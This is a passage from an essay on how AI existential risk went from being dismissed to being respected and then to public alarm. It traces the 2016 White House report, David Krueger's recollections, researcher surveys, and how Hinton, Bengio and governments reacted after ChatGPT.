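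Its main argument was that a government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the long-term fears are justified. The council thought the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while also paying for research on longer-term capabilities. This is sensible if the same remedies help with both present and long-term problems, as "Concrete Problems" suggests they do. The council quoted that paper's questions about the cleaning robot at length. The argument is less convincing if very capable machines would need separate remedies that take decades to prepare. A treaty limiting their development, for example, would do nothing about biased sentencing software, and a government that waited for clear evidence of danger might start negotiating too late.

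The council's response was to monitor progress toward general AI. Officials asked AI researchers which signs would show that it was getting close, and one suggestion was a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person. President Obama told *Wired*, in remarks quoted on MIRI's page, that he saw "some prudence" in looking for such benchmarks. He supposed that if general AI took three to five decades, a later generation would see it coming and work out what to do. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

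Both sides were pleased. MIRI called the result "very promising", and Etzioni wrote that the report had eased his concern about how the media misrepresented Bostrom's work. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was one of the few who complained. The council had said that many people compare AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suggested comparing it instead to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence about their motives, and they may simply have believed what most AI researchers were telling them.

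The document satisfied both MIRI and Etzioni, so it can't have resolved much of their disagreement. It did give AI risk a place in official policy, as a possibility that deserved some research and attention. Ten years earlier, a civil servant would have had trouble justifying even that.

### Respect without interest

David Krueger studied in Bengio's laboratory and later became a professor of AI and a public campaigner. In *Diary of a "Doomer"*, a 2026 series of blog posts, he recalls how other researchers treated him in about 2016, after "Concrete Problems" had appeared and a leading machine learning conference had held a workshop on AI safety. The open mockery had mostly stopped. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to keep AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision or some other specialty.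 If he asked whether they worried about it themselves, they said not really.

He found these conversations surreal. He had just told people that his subject might mean everyone's death, yet they treated it like any other research topic, and he felt that they were humouring him as they might a member of a cult. This respectability was not what he had hoped for.

Krueger is remembering private conversations from ten years earlier, and he has campaigned on the issue ever since, so he may recall the indifference more sharply than the interest. But his account closely matches the survey answers that Grace and colleagues collected in the same year, when most researchers accepted that the problem was at least moderately important but thought other problems in AI more valuable to work on. The agreement between a disappointed insider and a survey makes both more believable, and it suggests that the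 politeness was sincere. If researchers had been hiding their contempt, more than 11 percent of them would presumably have called the problem unreal when answering anonymously.

### After ChatGPT

Krueger thinks the next big change came from technology, when large language models showed researchers that the problems he had been describing were practical. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Hinton left Google over his fears about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, which he and Bengio signed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how quickly governments noticed. Within two weeks of the statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards governing AI globally and said the world must take the warnings of scientists and experts seriously.

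Fisher and Severini point out that Guterres spoke as if the experts agreed, when they were deeply divided about the danger and about whether general AI would transform society at all. Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he was "mildly depressed". Experts had been similarly divided in 2016, but the worried side now included two of the three best-known pioneers of deep learning.

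The number of people working on the problem also grew. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025. Both totals come from lists of organisations, and even 1,100 is small compared with the number of people building AI.

Researchers' knowledge of AI risk grew less than its respectability did. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42 percent agreed that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. Field also tested whether they knew the terms that safety researchers use. About 63 percent had never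 heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, although it is the central argument of Bostrom's book and of Omohundro's lecture about the chess robot.

Field's sample was probably more worried and better informed than AI researchers in general, because only one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied and about 9 percent of the sample worked on AI safety. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, which contradicts the table in the paper, where 37 percent knew at least a little about it. People can also understand an argument without knowing its name. But on either figure, many researchers would endorse concern about AI risk without knowing much about the reasons for it, which is roughly how Krueger remembers 2016.

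Krueger no longer relies on persuading his colleagues. He has set up a non-profit called Evitable, and he explained on the podcast For Humanity why he thinks research alone will not be enough and the public has to know about the danger. In 2026 he felt that public concern was finally becoming mainstream, but he remembered feeling that way before.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Hinton's case supports the sceptical view of the earlier respectability. He signed FLI's letter in 2015 and discussed the danger with Bostrom that year, but by his own admission he went on ignoring it until about 2023. If the letter, the conferences and the grants did not get the most famous person in deep learning to think hard about the problem, it is hard to see what they achieved beyond politeness. Language models changed his mind, and they would have done so without the Puerto Rico conference. The same is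 probably true of many researchers who had put the problem off because they expected decades of warning. In 2016, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues thought it would take about 43 years before machines were as likely as not to be able to prove, on their own, theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, but it took about ten. Anyone who had ranked AI risk low because such abilities seemed remote had to reconsider, whatever the subject's reputation had been.

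The argument on the other side is that people can be impressed by a machine without worrying about losing control of AI, as they were by Deep Blue and Watson. People could have treated ChatGPT purely as a matter of cheating students, lost jobs and false information, as many did. But Hinton and Bengio could turn to an argument about loss of control that others had spent years working out, and hundreds of people already worked on the problem full-time. Krueger, who had argued with his colleagues through the polite years, had a part in the 2023 statement, which used the same method as the 2015 open letter, a short text with a long list of eminent names. If only cranks had still discussed AI risk, Hinton would have had to show that he wasn't one before he could explain his fears, and Guterres might have waited longer to respond.

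These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the earlier work explains what people were alarmed about in 2023 and language models could explain why they became alarmed then. Hinton, for example, had accepted for years that people might be unable to control something more intelligent than themselves, and he changed his mind only about how soon such a thing would exist.

Nobody can determine how long the alarm would have taken without the earlier work, because several other things would have been different too, including the technology. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, partly because they feared what Google might do with AI. Without the worry of 2014 and 2015, the systems that frightened Hinton might have come later, or from somebody else.
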